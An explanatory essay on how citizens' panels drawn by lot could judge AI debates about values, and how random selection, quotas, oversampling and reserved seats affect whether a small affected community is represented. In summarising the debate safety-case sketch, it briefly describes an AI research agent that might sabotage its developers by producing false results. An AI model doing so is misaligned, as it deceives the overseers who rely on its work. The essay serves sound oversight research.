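# Protecting small minorities when citizen panels judge AI debates about values

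## How a citizen panel would judge an AI debate about values

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge picks the winner. In most of the research so far, the judge is a single person, or a weaker AI model standing in for one, and the question is factual. But AI systems also face questions of value, such as what an assistant should decline to do. For those, a panel of citizens chosen by lot seems a more defensible judge than any one person. However, a small community can bear most of the consequences of an answer and still hold only one seat on the panel, or none. Citizens' assemblies and related bodies have safeguards for such groups, and each would affect which debater wins in a different way.

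### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), written at the AI company OpenAI, proposed training AI systems by having them debate each other. Developers commonly train AI systems on human feedback. People rate what a system did, and the training pushes it towards whatever earned high ratings. This breaks down once people can no longer tell good work from bad. The 2018 proposal replaces the rating with a game. Two debaters see a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A judge reads everything and decides who won, perhaps after being told to choose the debater who said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum, meaning one debater's gain is the other's loss, so each does best by exposing the weak points in the other's case.

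"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of two debaters advising a judge on a holiday, one recommending Alaska and the other Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans that way until the first debater points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge did not have to think of the passport problem, and nobody went through every merit of both places. The debate followed one line of disagreement to a point that the judge could settle.

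In theory, this also works for questions far beyond the judge's own abilities. Suppose a debater claims to know how many prime numbers there are below some enormous number, far more than any person could count. The debater also has to give a count for each half of the range. If the total is wrong, at least one of those counts must be wrong too, and the opponent can point to it. The debater then splits that half again, the opponent points again, and after enough rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to check that the counts add up and test whether that number is prime.

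Irving and colleagues put this in the language of complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers. Replace the judge with a fast procedure H that takes in a question q and the statements x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on, and returns yes or no. The first debater wins if

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = yes,

that is, if there is an opening statement such that, whatever the opponent replies, there is a further statement, and so on to the end, for which H returns yes. A fast procedure working alone can solve only the problems in the class called P. With one proposed answer to check, it reaches the class NP, which computer scientists believe to be larger. With a long debate and perfect play it reaches PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. The theorem is that for any problem in PSPACE one can choose a judge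 H such that perfect play solves it. They offer this as an analogy only, since real debaters do not play perfectly and people are not procedures.

Whether debate works with people depends on a claim that Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) leave to experiment in *AI safety via debate*, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Their own evidence was modest. The judge in their main experiment was a small image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. When the pixels were random, the judge named the right digit 59.4 percent of the time. When an honest debater and a lying one took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9 percent of the time. Later results have been mixed. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, report that debate made judges more accurate when the debaters had information the judges lacked,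 but that this gain had not carried over to set-ups with little or no such gap.

The 2018 paper proposed debate in the hope that it would help AI systems learn complex human goals. The 2025 paper, which Buhl, Irving and their co-authors wrote from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has a much narrower aim. It sketches a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. The system here is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by producing false results. The argument depends on four claims. The first is that training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing its strategy. The second is that at this equilibrium wrong answers make up at most a small, known fraction. The third is that continued training during use stops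 the fraction from drifting upwards, and the fourth is that the setting can tolerate the remaining errors. Buhl and her co-authors do not think anyone can make a strong version of this argument yet, and they count good human judgement among the hardest parts. They also exclude questions that involve value judgements.

### Reward or decision

People can use the outcome of a debate in two ways, and the 2025 sketch includes both. In training, the outcome serves as a reward. The developer runs many debates, and after each one an algorithm adjusts the systems to make winning moves more likely. No single result matters much, because the developer cares about the habit the systems acquire. After training, the system can answer without a debate, and the developer hopes it gives the answer that would have won one. Human judges are expensive, so Irving and colleagues expected a model trained to predict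 the judges' choices to score most of the debates. Buhl and colleagues also assume a simulated judge, which could imitate an average or a sample of several people.

The outcome can also be a decision in itself. In the sketch, the AI agent works in an isolated data centre and sends back something like a research paper. The developers put the paper through several separate debates and use it only if it is judged true in every one.

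A panel of citizens suits the second use better, I would guess most readers will agree, though the reason is mundane.

According to *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), an essay on the human side of debate, training might take millions to tens of millions of short interactions with people. A hundred citizens meeting for a few days cannot supply that many. They could settle one important question, or they could judge a modest number of debates, from which a model would learn to imitate their judgments.

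### Why a question of values has no answer key

Suppose the question is whether an AI assistant should retell a small community's sacred stories to anyone who asks. Debater A argues that it should, and Debater B argues that it should do so only with the community's permission. Debater A might claim that the stories are already in any large library, and Debater B might reply that a collector published them against the elders' wishes. These are factual claims, and debate could help a judge check them in the usual way. If both are true, the judge must still decide how much the community's say over its stories should weigh against other people's freedom to hear them. The debate about primes came down to one number, but no further argument can reduce this question to something a judge can check.

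Questions about values may have correct answers, and the 2019 essay leaves that open. It argues that nobody can yet use an objective sense of "good" as a training target, and that without a source of truth nobody can measure whether a debate reached the right conclusion. Experimenters therefore start with questions whose answers they know and the judges don't. For debates about values, they have no known answers to check the result against.

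The theorem about perfect play allows one to choose the judge, H, to fit the problem. With primes, the problem comes first and everybody agrees on what H must check, but with the sacred stories there is no agreed problem apart from H. A judge with different convictions therefore leads perfect play to a different answer, and nothing outside the debate shows which judge was better.

Sometimes the right answer may also depend on the community. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* gives an example from the trust game, an experiment in which one player hands over money and the other decides how much to return. In one community the correct thing may be to return at least half, which a researcher can learn by asking people there who have played. In another community the answer may differ. The sacred stories seem to be a similar case. Debater B could make that argument, which also bears on who should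 judge.

Debate researchers know about the gap. Irving and colleagues granted that someone could easily trust debate to tell cats from dogs and still doubt it for complex moral questions, and they asked whether people can be argued out of initially wrong moral sentiments. AISI's *Cognitive Science* research agenda assumes that an AI system's output has a quality that is knowable in theory, even if judges cannot see it at once. That seems reasonable for computer code, but for the stories it takes for granted most of what is in dispute.

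### A panel drawn by lot

If the choice of judge partly settles the result, somebody has to justify the choice. AI companies currently write the policies they train into their systems (*Alignment as Jurisprudence*, 2026). Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, argues that because people hold many different beliefs about value, principles for AI should treat them fairly. A company that gave the final say to its own staff, to paid raters or to a committee of ethicists would have to explain why it chose those people. A lottery is easier to defend, because everyone has the same chance of a seat and the people chosen, taken together, resemble the public.

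Sortition means choosing the members of a body by lot. Its best-known modern form is the citizens' assembly, a randomly selected group of residents who learn about a public question, discuss it and make recommendations. DemocracyNext, which publishes a guide to running assemblies, describes a two-stage lottery. Organisers first invite between 2,000 and 30,000 randomly chosen people. They then hold a second draw among those who accept, so that the final group broadly matches the community in gender, age, location and some measure of social or economic position. Members hear from experts and interested parties, question them, and deliberate for at least four full days. Local assemblies tend to have 25 to 40 members, while national ones in Ireland and France have had between 100 and 185.

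Organisers can secure the match with quotas. A quota is a minimum or maximum number of seats set for a group before the lottery. For example, a panel of 100 might need at least 48 and at most 52 women. DemocracyNext advises against adding many criteria, because it becomes hard to put together a panel that meets them all. So a community that makes up 1% of the population will usually have no quota unless the question gives organisers a reason to set one.

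A panel that judged an AI debate would be an assembly with a narrower task. The panellists would read or watch the debate and vote on which debater won, and their collective decision, or failure to reach one, would be the verdict. They would also depend more on what the debaters chose to tell them. Assembly members can meet the people concerned and call their own witnesses, but panellists given only the debate would learn about the community from the two AI systems, or from a community member who happened to be on the panel.

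### The sacred stories in numbers

The case of the sacred stories and all its numbers are fictional. The community makes up 1 percent of the population, and the panel has 100 seats. After the debate, 10 percent of community members favour Debater A. Among everyone else, 60 percent favour A in the "divided" version and 85 percent in the "broad majority" version. The bottom row of the table shows the result if the community has one seat, in proportion to its size, and the member who fills it is among the 90 percent who favour B.

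| | Divided | Broad majority |
|---|---|---|
| Community members who favour A | 10% | 10% |
| Everyone else who favours A | 60% | 85% |
| Whole population in favour of A | 59.5% | 84.25% |
| Panel vote, A to B | 59–41 | 84–16 |

Under simple majority rule, A wins both times. Real panels drawn at random would vary around these figures, but even in the divided version more than 95 in 100 would give A a majority. The community's seat hardly changes the count, which would be about 60 to 40 and 85 to 15 without it.

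If 100 members of the community judge the same debate instead, B wins 90 to 10. Neither result is obviously correct. The public has some claim to decide what a widely used assistant will say. The community is the affected community here because it bears most of the consequences, and it has some claim not to lose control of its stories to people who lose nothing either way.

Four devices fall between those two extremes. Oversampling gives the affected community more seats than its share of the population would. A supermajority threshold requires an answer to win more than a simple majority of votes, often 80 percent, and a consensus rule requires nearly everyone to agree. Separate approval requires an answer to win both in the whole panel and among the affected community. A minority report leaves the result unchanged and publishes the dissenters' view and reasons alongside it.

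### What anyone has tried

The four devices have been studied in human groups such as citizens' assemblies, where no AI system argued either side, while the evidence on AI debate comes almost entirely from factual questions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), for example, two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o argued over three rounds about whether a disputed factual claim was true or false. Human judges could question either copy, and they recorded their judgement and confidence before and after the debate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had groups of judges vote or deliberate, but again on topics with known answers.

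Searches of recent preprints in October 2026 found no trial in which a representative panel judged an AI debate on a question of values, with or without protection for a minority. They could have missed a trial reported only in the news or on an organisation's website. Among related work, Carro and colleagues mention one earlier debate experiment, from 2025, that used subjective questions, but they also note that existing experiments had used a single judge per debate. *Value-Rich, Differently Organized* (2026) uses a rating form on which people score how clearly and steadily an AI-generated debate expresses values, without choosing a winner. The AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic have both begun to use public deliberation about values to guide their models, although according to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* neither had fully incorporated the results.

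*AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, lists "plural and contested values" among five bottlenecks in human supervision of AI. AISI counts it as an open problem whether pooling several people's judgements, or letting them talk first, improves the training of AI systems. Until someone runs the experiment, we can only estimate how a device for protecting minorities would change a panel's verdict, either by calculating with invented vote shares or by inferring from human assemblies. The inference is weaker than the arithmetic, because members of those assemblies listened to experts and to each other, and none of them had to choose between two AI systems trained to win their votes.

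## How often a random draw leaves a small group out

The table for the sacred stories gave the community one seat in a hundred, in proportion to its size. A real lottery would produce that result a little more than a third of the time, and would give the community no seat about as often.

The calculation is short. Let s be a group's share of the population and n the number of seats. One draw misses the group with probability 1 − s. The population is so much larger than the panel that taking one person out hardly changes the odds for the next draw, so the chance that all n draws miss the group is

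(1 − s)ⁿ.

For the community, s is 0.01 and n is 100, so the chance that the panel includes none of its members is 0.99^100, or about 0.366. The table below gives the same chance for other groups and panel sizes. *The Limits of Representativeness in Citizens' Assemblies* (Spada and Peixoto, 2025) is the source for two of the sizes. The median panel in an international dataset has 40 seats, and the political scientist Robert Dahl suggested 1,000 when he first proposed such panels. The 185-seat column represents the largest national assemblies.

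| Group's share of the population | 40 seats | 100 seats | 185 seats | 1,000 seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 96.1% | 90.5% | 83.1% | 36.8% |
| 0.5% | 81.8% | 60.6% | 39.6% | 0.7% |
| 1% | 66.9% | 36.6% | 15.6% | under 0.1% |
| 2% | 44.6% | 13.3% | 2.4% | under 0.1% |
| 5% | 12.9% | 0.6% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

A group that makes up a share s of the population has at least a 95 percent chance of a seat on a random panel of n people when (1 − s)ⁿ, its chance of being left out, is at most 0.05. For a 1 percent group, that takes a panel of 299. The required size is roughly 3 divided by s, so a group of one in a thousand needs a panel of nearly 3,000.

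Draws that give a small community extra seats don't make up for draws that give it none. On a panel of 100, a community that makes up 1 percent of the population gets no seat 36.6 percent of the time, one seat 37.0 percent, two seats 18.5 percent, and three or more 7.9 percent. A member who does get a seat may also disagree with most of the community. One member in ten favours Debater A and the rest favour Debater B, so the chance that the panel includes no community member who favours B is 0.991¹⁰⁰, or about 40 percent.

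The missing vote itself rarely matters. The larger loss is that nobody in the room can correct a debater who gets the stories wrong.

### Why real panels do worse

These figures assume that everyone drawn turns up. Spada, of the University of Southampton, and Peixoto, of the World Bank, examined real panels using a crowdsourced dataset of citizens' assemblies and similar smaller bodies. The dataset is kept by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Half of the panels had 40 members or fewer and three quarters had fewer than 78. Even with 78 seats, a random draw would leave out a 1 percent group 46 percent of the time.

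Small panels also make the majority less predictable. Spada and Peixoto give the example of a policy that 60 percent of the population supports. Of many random samples of 40 people, 95 in 100 would show support between 45 and 75 percent. In the divided version of the sacred stories, a panel of 40 would choose Debater B about 8 times in 100 and tie another 6 times. This helps the community, but only by chance. The extra votes for B come mostly from outsiders, and the same chance could defeat a community that most of the public supported.

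Most people invited to join a panel don't accept. Among the 343 processes in the dataset with a usable figure, the median acceptance rate was 4 percent, and nine in ten had rates below 11 percent. The data are rough, since about half of the entries give no rate and Spada and Peixoto excluded one listed at 367 percent. Organisers also count acceptance differently. For the UK's Citizens' Assembly on Brexit in 2017, they contacted 5,000 people, of whom 2,742 expressed interest and 1,155 agreed to join the pool of volunteers, so the rate was 55 or 23 percent depending on which group is counted.

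People don't refuse invitations at random, so a low acceptance rate can reduce a small group's chance of a seat. Spada and Peixoto cite a 2017 study by Jacquet, who found that people declined because, among other things, they felt alienated from politics, avoided public meetings or doubted that the panel would change anything. Members of a community that has been in a long dispute with the authorities may well have more of these reasons than most, though that is a guess. If they accept invitations half as often as everyone else, the community makes up only about 0.5 percent of the volunteers, and its chance of having no seat on a panel of 100 rises from 37 to 60 percent.

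The list that organisers draw invitations from can make this worse. Electoral registers, for example, may leave out immigrants, homeless people, people in informal settlements and people who don't vote. If the list missed a third of the community, the 60 percent chance of leaving it out entirely would rise to 71 percent.

Compulsory service would prevent refusals, but American juries, which use it, are still often disproportionately white, older and more educated. Pollsters correct for underrepresentation by weighting. If a survey reaches half as many members of a group as it should, they count each of those members' answers twice. Panellists have one vote each, and Spada and Peixoto think that weighting those votes would require a fundamental change in what people accept as a legitimate decision. Weighting also can't help a group with nobody on the panel. Spada and Peixoto also doubt that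 a supermajority threshold makes up for a small sample.

Spada and Peixoto suggest running several independent panels on the same question and combining the results. This might suit AI debate better than assemblies, because assembly panels that each write their own recommendations won't produce matching ones, while a debate has two fixed answers, so adding up votes is easy. Eight panels of 40 would have 320 seats between them, and the community would have a 96 percent chance of at least one. On average, though, it would sit on only two or three panels, and the others would decide without meeting anyone from it. As far as Spada and Peixoto know, nobody has yet run parallel panels drawn from one large representative sample.

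### From volunteers to a panel

Organisers usually use software for the second draw, which picks panellists from among the volunteers. Gambhir, Flanigan and Roth (2025) name three aims for this draw in *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition*: a fixed number of panellists, a panel that resembles the public, and chances of selection that are as equal as possible.

Quotas can prevent a lottery from giving every volunteer an equal chance of a seat. Suppose 400 people volunteer for 100 seats, and 300 of them have a degree. If the quotas allow at most 23 graduates, a graduate's average chance of a seat is below 8 percent, while at least 77 of the 100 non-graduates must be chosen. Equal chances would be 25 percent for everyone, which no lottery can provide under these quotas. The software can only make the chances as equal as the quotas allow.

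A panel is feasible if it meets every quota. A selection method assigns each feasible panel P a probability λ(P), and a volunteer's chance of serving is the sum of λ(P) over the feasible panels that include them. Under any method, the volunteers' chances add up to the number of seats.

The method now in wide use comes from a 2021 *Nature* article by Flanigan and colleagues. As de Azevedo and Gölz (2026) explain in *Maximally Random Sortition*, it builds a list of feasible panels and gives each one a probability, so that volunteers' chances of selection are as equal as possible. One version, Leximin, raises the lowest chance as far as possible. Another, Goldilocks, also holds down the highest chances. Organisers can then draw one panel from a numbered list in public, for instance with a lottery machine. According to *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026), at least 40 assemblies have used one of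 the algorithms from the *Nature* article.

Even when every volunteer has the same chance of being chosen, how often a small group is left out can vary widely. Suppose that the community supplied four of the 400 volunteers and that each has a 25 percent chance. They will hold one seat on average. Without changing anyone's chance, the software could seat exactly one of them every time, or it could seat all four on a quarter of the panels and none on the rest, which would leave the community out 75 percent of the time. A plain draw of 100 names out of the 400 falls between these extremes and leaves all four out about 31 percent of the time.

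De Azevedo and Gölz point out that many different lotteries give volunteers the same individual chances of selection. Organisers do not normally choose among these lotteries, and the details of the program determine which one they use. De Azevedo and Gölz also note that the lotteries draw from short lists of panels, so one volunteer's selection can depend strongly on another's.

A seat won this way may not last, because panellists often drop out around the first day. A large group can lose a member and still be represented, but if one panellist in ten drops out and nobody replaces them, a community with a single seat has a one in ten chance of losing it. Gambhir and colleagues designed a selection method that builds in some protection against dropouts before anyone knows who will leave.

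### Quotas on other traits

Organisers could guarantee the community a place by setting a quota of at least one seat for it, provided that some of its members volunteered. Quotas based on other characteristics help little. Suppose the whole community lives in one region with 5 percent of the population, and a quota gives that region exactly five of the 100 seats. The community then makes up a fifth of the people eligible for those seats. The chance that it gets none of them is 0.8⁵, or 33 percent, compared with 37 percent without a quota. Quotas on gender or age would help even less, assuming that the community has a typical mix of genders and ages.

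Quotas on combinations of traits quickly require very large panels. Spada and Peixoto use age, income, education and location, each divided into five equal groups, and gender, divided into two. That makes 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 × 2 combinations, so a panel would need 1,250 seats to include one person of each kind. If ethnicity replaces one of the five-group traits, the other traits form 5 × 5 × 5 × 2, or 250, combinations. To include one member of a 10 percent minority in each while keeping the proportions right, the panel would need ten seats per combination, or 2,500. For a 1 percent minority, it would need 100 seats per combination, or 25,000. Even then, one person would have to speak for all minority members with the same combination of other traits.

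Organisations that run these lotteries therefore tend to recommend two or three "hard" targets, for which the software exactly fills a separate group for each combination of categories, and several "soft" targets, which it balances only roughly. Using age, education and gender as hard targets creates 5 × 5 × 2 = 50 groups, so a panel of 50 has just enough seats for one person from each.

Somebody also has to choose the traits. *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies* (2026) reports that different groups of respondents weight characteristics differently. If members of the community care most about having one of their own on the panel, and everyone else cares most about age and region, a survey of the public will leave the community off the list of traits.

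A panel that meets for several days could judge several AI debates, all with the same quotas. One debate might concern the sacred stories and the next people with a rare disease. Each question affects a different community, and a panel of 40 or 100 is too small to have a quota for every community that might turn out to matter. A quota works best when organisers choose the question first and then build a panel for it.

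### The most random lottery

De Azevedo and Gölz propose a different aim for the software. Instead of making individual chances as equal as possible, their method, MaxEntropy, makes the lottery as random as the quotas allow. They measure randomness by entropy,

H(λ) = −Σ λ(P) log λ(P),

where the sum runs over all feasible panels. Entropy is highest when every feasible panel has the same probability. In principle one could run this lottery by hand: draw the right number of volunteers blindly, check the quotas, and start again if the panel breaks one. In practice that would take far too long, so their program counts how many ways there are to complete a partly filled panel and uses the counts to pick each member with the right probability. It produced a panel for 78 of 86 real selection problems, most of them from the Sortition Foundation in the UK, MASS LBP in Canada and the newDemocracy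 Foundation in Australia.

The test most relevant to an unlisted group removed one set of quotas at a time, such as those on age, ran each selection method without it, and checked how often the panel still met the missing quotas. The list-based software did worse than MaxEntropy. In many cases its chance of meeting the missing quotas was exactly zero, because no panel on its list met them. Its panels also had fewer distinct combinations of traits, with Leximin scoring 0.82 and MaxEntropy 0.91 on a normalised scale.

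The problem seems to come from the short lists rather than the goal of equal chances. De Azevedo and Gölz also built a version, FairMaxEntropy, that takes the individual chances from Leximin and finds the most random lottery that matches them. It scored 0.91 too.

The results don't show that MaxEntropy would include the community more often, because meeting a whole set of age quotas is a stricter test than seating one person from one group. MaxEntropy would at least prevent the accident in which all four volunteers always appear together or not at all. However, it can leave some individuals with very little chance of selection. Across 47 selection problems, the least likely volunteer had on average a 3.4 percent chance under MaxEntropy and an 8.0 percent chance under Leximin. If the community's few volunteers had traits that were already plentiful in the pool, Leximin might serve them better.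 FairMaxEntropy looks like the safest of the three, although it is slow and finished with Leximin's chances on only 48 of the 86 problems.

None of these methods selects people because of the sacred stories. If the community has four volunteers in a pool of 400, and the quotas neither favour nor disfavour them, even the most random lottery would leave the community out about 31 percent of the time.

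### When a group is too small to have a claim

Some researchers start from the number of seats a group is entitled to, usually based on proportionality. Takatsuji (2026), in *Selecting Proportional Juries*, states this principle for American juries. If a group makes up a share s of the people available and the jury has n seats, the group should get at least s × n seats, rounded down to a whole number. Ten people in a pool of 30 are therefore entitled to four seats on a jury of 12. A group of two in the same pool is not entitled to any, because its share comes to 0.8 of a seat.

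A group smaller than 1/n of the population has no claim to a seat on a panel of n. The community, at 1% of the population, can claim one seat on a panel of 100 but none on a panel of 99. Its proportional share of a panel of 40 is 0.4 of a seat.

The cut-off makes sense because if every group of 0.5 percent could demand a seat, a panel of 100 might face 200 separate demands. But the principle does not account for how much each group has at stake. The community would have the same claim if the debate were about parking fees, and anyone who thinks the sacred stories are different needs a principle other than proportionality to justify that view.

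### Seats spread over several panels

Some places now run permanent assemblies. The German-speaking community of Belgium set one up in 2019, with a standing council and rotating citizens' panels. In *Temporal Panel Selection in Ongoing Citizens' Assemblies*, Kalaycı and Micha (2026) ask whether a group too small for any single panel could be represented across a series of them.

The paper's opening example has a population of four groups, making up a half, a quarter, an eighth and an eighth. A panel of four gives two seats to the largest group and one to the next, which leaves one seat for the two smallest. Over two panels in a row, each of those two groups can hold that seat once.

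Suppose there are N people and every panel has n seats. Kalaycı and Micha would like any group of at least N/n people to have a representative on each panel, and any group of at least N/(t × n) people to have one somewhere in the first t panels. Larger groups should get proportionally more seats, and everyone should have the same chance of serving at some point in the series. On panels of 40, the community would have no claim to a seat for the first two panels, but after the third it could claim one of the 120 seats filled so far.

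Kalaycı and Micha can prove only a weaker guarantee. They treat the difference between people as a distance, which organisers could calculate from traits such as age and region. A group counts as represented if some panellist is close enough to one of its members, whether or not the panellist belongs to it. "Close enough" means within a fixed multiple of the group's radius, the distance from the most central person to the group's farthest member. The multiple is 19 if the group must be represented only across all the panels combined. If each panel must also represent it separately, the bound grows roughly fourfold with every panel in the series, and for ten panels 4¹⁰ is about a million. These are worst cases, and panellists in practice could be much closer to the group. The paper reports only proofs, with no tests on real or simulated assemblies, and its methods require organisers to know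 the number and size of the panels in advance.

The choice of distance measure matters more to the community than the multiple. If the measure uses only age, education and region, an outsider who matches on those traits can stand in for a community member. Even if it includes community membership, a multiple of 19 is loose enough that an outsider could still stand in.

They also found that drawing one large body and then choosing smaller panels from it, which might be a natural way to staff a long run of AI debates, can leave out a group large enough to claim a seat. In their example, nine people live along a line, three of them at the far end. A fair panel of four includes one of those three. Choosing three people from the four, in a way that is fair to the four, can drop that person, although the far-end group is a third of the population and can claim one of the three seats. This cannot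 happen when the larger panel's size is a multiple of the smaller panel's.

A series of panels could work well when a developer trains a model to imitate the judgments of many panels. A community member who sits on every third panel then contributes to what the model learns, though mostly on other people's questions. A series helps much less when a single debate settles whether an assistant will retell the sacred stories, because the community's turn may come on a panel that judges something else.

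If everyone in the population has the same chance of serving, there is a limit to how often any rotation can include a small group. A 1 percent group holds 0.4 of a seat on average on a panel of 40. Since each panel that includes the group gives it at least one whole seat, it can appear on at most 40 panels in 100, compared with 33 under a plain lottery. On a panel of 100, organisers could reserve one seat for the group without changing anyone's chances, since one seat is its exact share. On a panel of 40, a reserved seat would give each member of the group about two and a half times the chance that other people have, which is a mild form of oversampling.

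## Giving the affected community extra seats

Organisers use the word oversampling for giving a group more seats than its share, but also for two milder practices. They may send a group extra invitations because its members often decline, or reserve a seat or two so that the group is present at all. In the sacred stories case, extra invitations would bring the community back to an average of about one seat in 100, and a reserved seat would guarantee that seat. Only a much larger block of seats could turn a majority vote against Debater A.

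### Extra invitations

If members of a group accept invitations half as often as other people, organisers can invite twice as many of them. Steel, Bolduc and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Representation and Diversity in Deliberative Minipublics*, give the example of a group with 5 percent of the population that receives 10 percent of the invitations. The sacred-stories community would need about 2 percent. Its share of the volunteers would then return to about 1 percent, and its chance of having no seat on a panel of 100 would fall from 60 percent to 37 percent. The extra invitations only make up for the refusals, so the community could still end up without a seat because it is small.

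This is probably the least disputed form of oversampling. The OECD's good practice principles, as DemocracyNext reproduces them, allow it as a way to make a panel more representative.

Some organisers instead follow up with people who ignore the invitation letter. Juliane Baruck describes in Democracy Technologies how the German group she works for, Es geht LOS, does this. To fill 100 seats by post, organisers might write to 4,000 people and choose among the roughly 280 who reply. Es geht LOS draws 100 people, visits those who don't answer, and asks what they would need in order to come. It may then pay for childcare, find a translator or talk to an employer, and it draws a replacement only if someone still refuses. Baruck reports that 96 percent of members recruited by post had voted in Germany's federal elections, against 77 percent of those recruited by her group's method, which is roughly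 the turnout of the whole public. These figures come from Es geht LOS itself, but the direction of the difference is plausible.

To give a community extra seats, organisers have to know who belongs to it, and an ordinary address list doesn't show that. If all the members live in one region and make up a fifth of its residents, extra invitations sent there will mostly reach people outside the community. Organisers would probably need the community's help, for instance a membership roll.

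### Reserved seats

In 2003 the Canadian province of British Columbia set up a citizens' assembly to review its voting system, and it ended up reserving two seats for Indigenous members. *Making Every Vote Count* (2004), the technical report of the British Columbia Citizens' Assembly on Electoral Reform, describes how staff wrote to 23,034 randomly chosen people, of whom 964 came to selection meetings. Staff then drew 158 members, one man and one woman for each of the province's 79 electoral districts. They found no Indigenous member in the files, so they contacted everyone to check. One non-Indigenous member held Indian status through marriage, and another had recently discovered Métis ancestry.

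The chair of the Citizens' Assembly on Electoral Reform asked the provincial cabinet for two more seats and got them. Staff then wrote to everyone who had attended a selection meeting without being chosen, and telephoned those who reported Indigenous ancestry to ask about their status and their ties to the community. They drew one man and one woman from those who were band members, belonged to Métis associations or were active in Indigenous organisations. This brought the assembly to 160 members, plus a chair who voted only to break ties. In *Why did the Assembly expand to 160 members?* (2003), the organisers called the Indigenous perspective "glaringly absent" and said that the assembly's credibility depended on including it. They also stressed that both new members came from the original random list.

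Two seats out of 160 is 1.25 percent. Any group that made up a larger share of the province's population would still have been underrepresented, so the two seats guaranteed a presence but very little voting weight.

The assembly had also oversampled people in small districts, though it didn't use that word, by giving every district two seats regardless of population. According to the technical report, there were 9,410 women in the North Coast district and 24,990 in Penticton–Okanagan Valley, so a woman on the North Coast had about 2.7 times the chance of a seat, leaving aside any difference in volunteering rates. Extra weight for thinly populated places is familiar from elections and seldom needs defending, but it departs from equal chances just as extra seats for a particular people would.

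Organisers can also make ancestry a selection criterion from the start. The National Civic League's *Applying Seven Principles for Citizens' Assemblies to the Yukon Citizens' Assembly* describes how Yukon, a territory in northern Canada, did this for its assembly on electoral reform. The assembly had 38 members, two from each of 19 districts. The territory's statistics office chose them from about 1,800 volunteers using age, gender and Indigenous ancestry. According to Bürgerrat's *Yukon voters follow citizens' assembly*, the members reflected the population on those three traits. A proportional target works for a sizeable group, but not for one as small as the sacred-stories community.

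A panel that recruits a minimum number of people from a minority may lose them before the vote. In 2024 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British research centre, commissioned a citizens' jury on whether to legalise assisted dying in England. The organisers set minimum targets for ethnic minorities, disabled people and the different attitudes to assisted dying. According to the council's *Citizens' Jury*, people whose disability limits them "a lot" are 7.3 percent of the population and held two of the 34 places at recruitment. Four recruits withdrew before the first session and two more were unwell on the last day. None of the remaining 28 had a disability that limited them a lot.

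Their two votes would not have changed the outcome. Twenty jurors supported a change in the law, seven opposed it and one was undecided, according to Independent Nurse's *Citizens' jury calls for legalising assisted dying*. But the question affects severely disabled people more than most, and none of them remained on the jury at the end. If one panellist in ten drops out, reserving a second seat cuts the chance of losing everyone in the community's reserved seats from 10 percent to 1 percent, assuming departures are independent. So even an organiser who only wants the community to be present should probably reserve more than one seat.

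A community can also take part without a seat. Organisers of a citizens' assembly on Auckland's water supply picked 40 members from 320 respondents to match the city's demographics. According to the New Zealand Public Service Commission's *Deliberative processes*, the members met the Mana Whenua Kaitiaki Forum as part of their learning. Mana whenua are the Māori with traditional authority over a place. A similar meeting would give the sacred-stories panel someone who could correct a debater's mistakes.

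### A large block of seats

Organisers in Porirua, a city near Wellington, went much further in 2025. The local Māori tribe, Ngāti Toa, and a citizens' group called The People Speak ran a climate assembly with two bodies. According to the NZ Herald, they put 12,000 invitations in letterboxes and drew 50 people by lot, who took part alongside another 50 from Ngāti Toa. The lottery group was about 20 percent Māori and about 20 percent Pasifika (people of Pacific Island descent), matching the city's population (Wesley Community Action, *Porirua Te Tiriti Citizens' Assembly a first*). The Ngāti Toa group considered the same question and heard most of the same experts. Near the end, the two groups met and combined their findings into one set, according to co-organiser Peter Glensor.

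Ngāti Toa took part as a treaty partner. In the Māori text of Te Tiriti o Waitangi, the 1840 treaty with the British Crown, Māori kept authority over their lands. Beausoleil's *Decolonizing Deliberation* (2025) argues that allotting panel seats by population can reinforce the dominance of settlers, who greatly outnumber Indigenous people. Beausoleil was the project's independent evaluator and published only with Ngāti Toa's approval, so her article is a good guide to the organisers' reasoning but a weaker test of it. The published accounts describe two groups merging their recommendations, and none mentions a pooled vote. An AI debate has only two answers, so a panel on the sacred stories would have no recommendations to merge and would have to count votes.

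Suppose the community has k of the 100 seats, its members split in the usual 10 to 90, and nobody changes their mind. In the divided version, Debater A gets on average

0.1k + 0.6(100 − k) = 60 − 0.5k

votes. Each seat that passes from an outsider to a community member therefore costs A half a vote. At 20 seats the panel ties, and the community needs more than 20 before a majority vote turns against A. In the broad majority version A gets 85 − 0.75k votes, and it takes 47 seats.

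| Community seats out of 100 | A's average votes, divided | A's average votes, broad majority | A member's chance of serving, compared with an outsider's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.5 | 84.25 | equal |
| 10 | 55 | 77.5 | 11 times |
| 21 | 49.5 | 69.25 | 26 times |
| 47 | 36.5 | 49.75 | 88 times |
| 50 | 35 | 47.5 | 99 times |

With half the seats, as in Porirua, a pooled vote would go to B in both versions, even where 84 percent of the population favours A. Ten seats, which many people would already call generous for 1 percent of the population, change neither result. (Under an 80 percent rule, seven seats would be enough to stop A in the broad majority version.)

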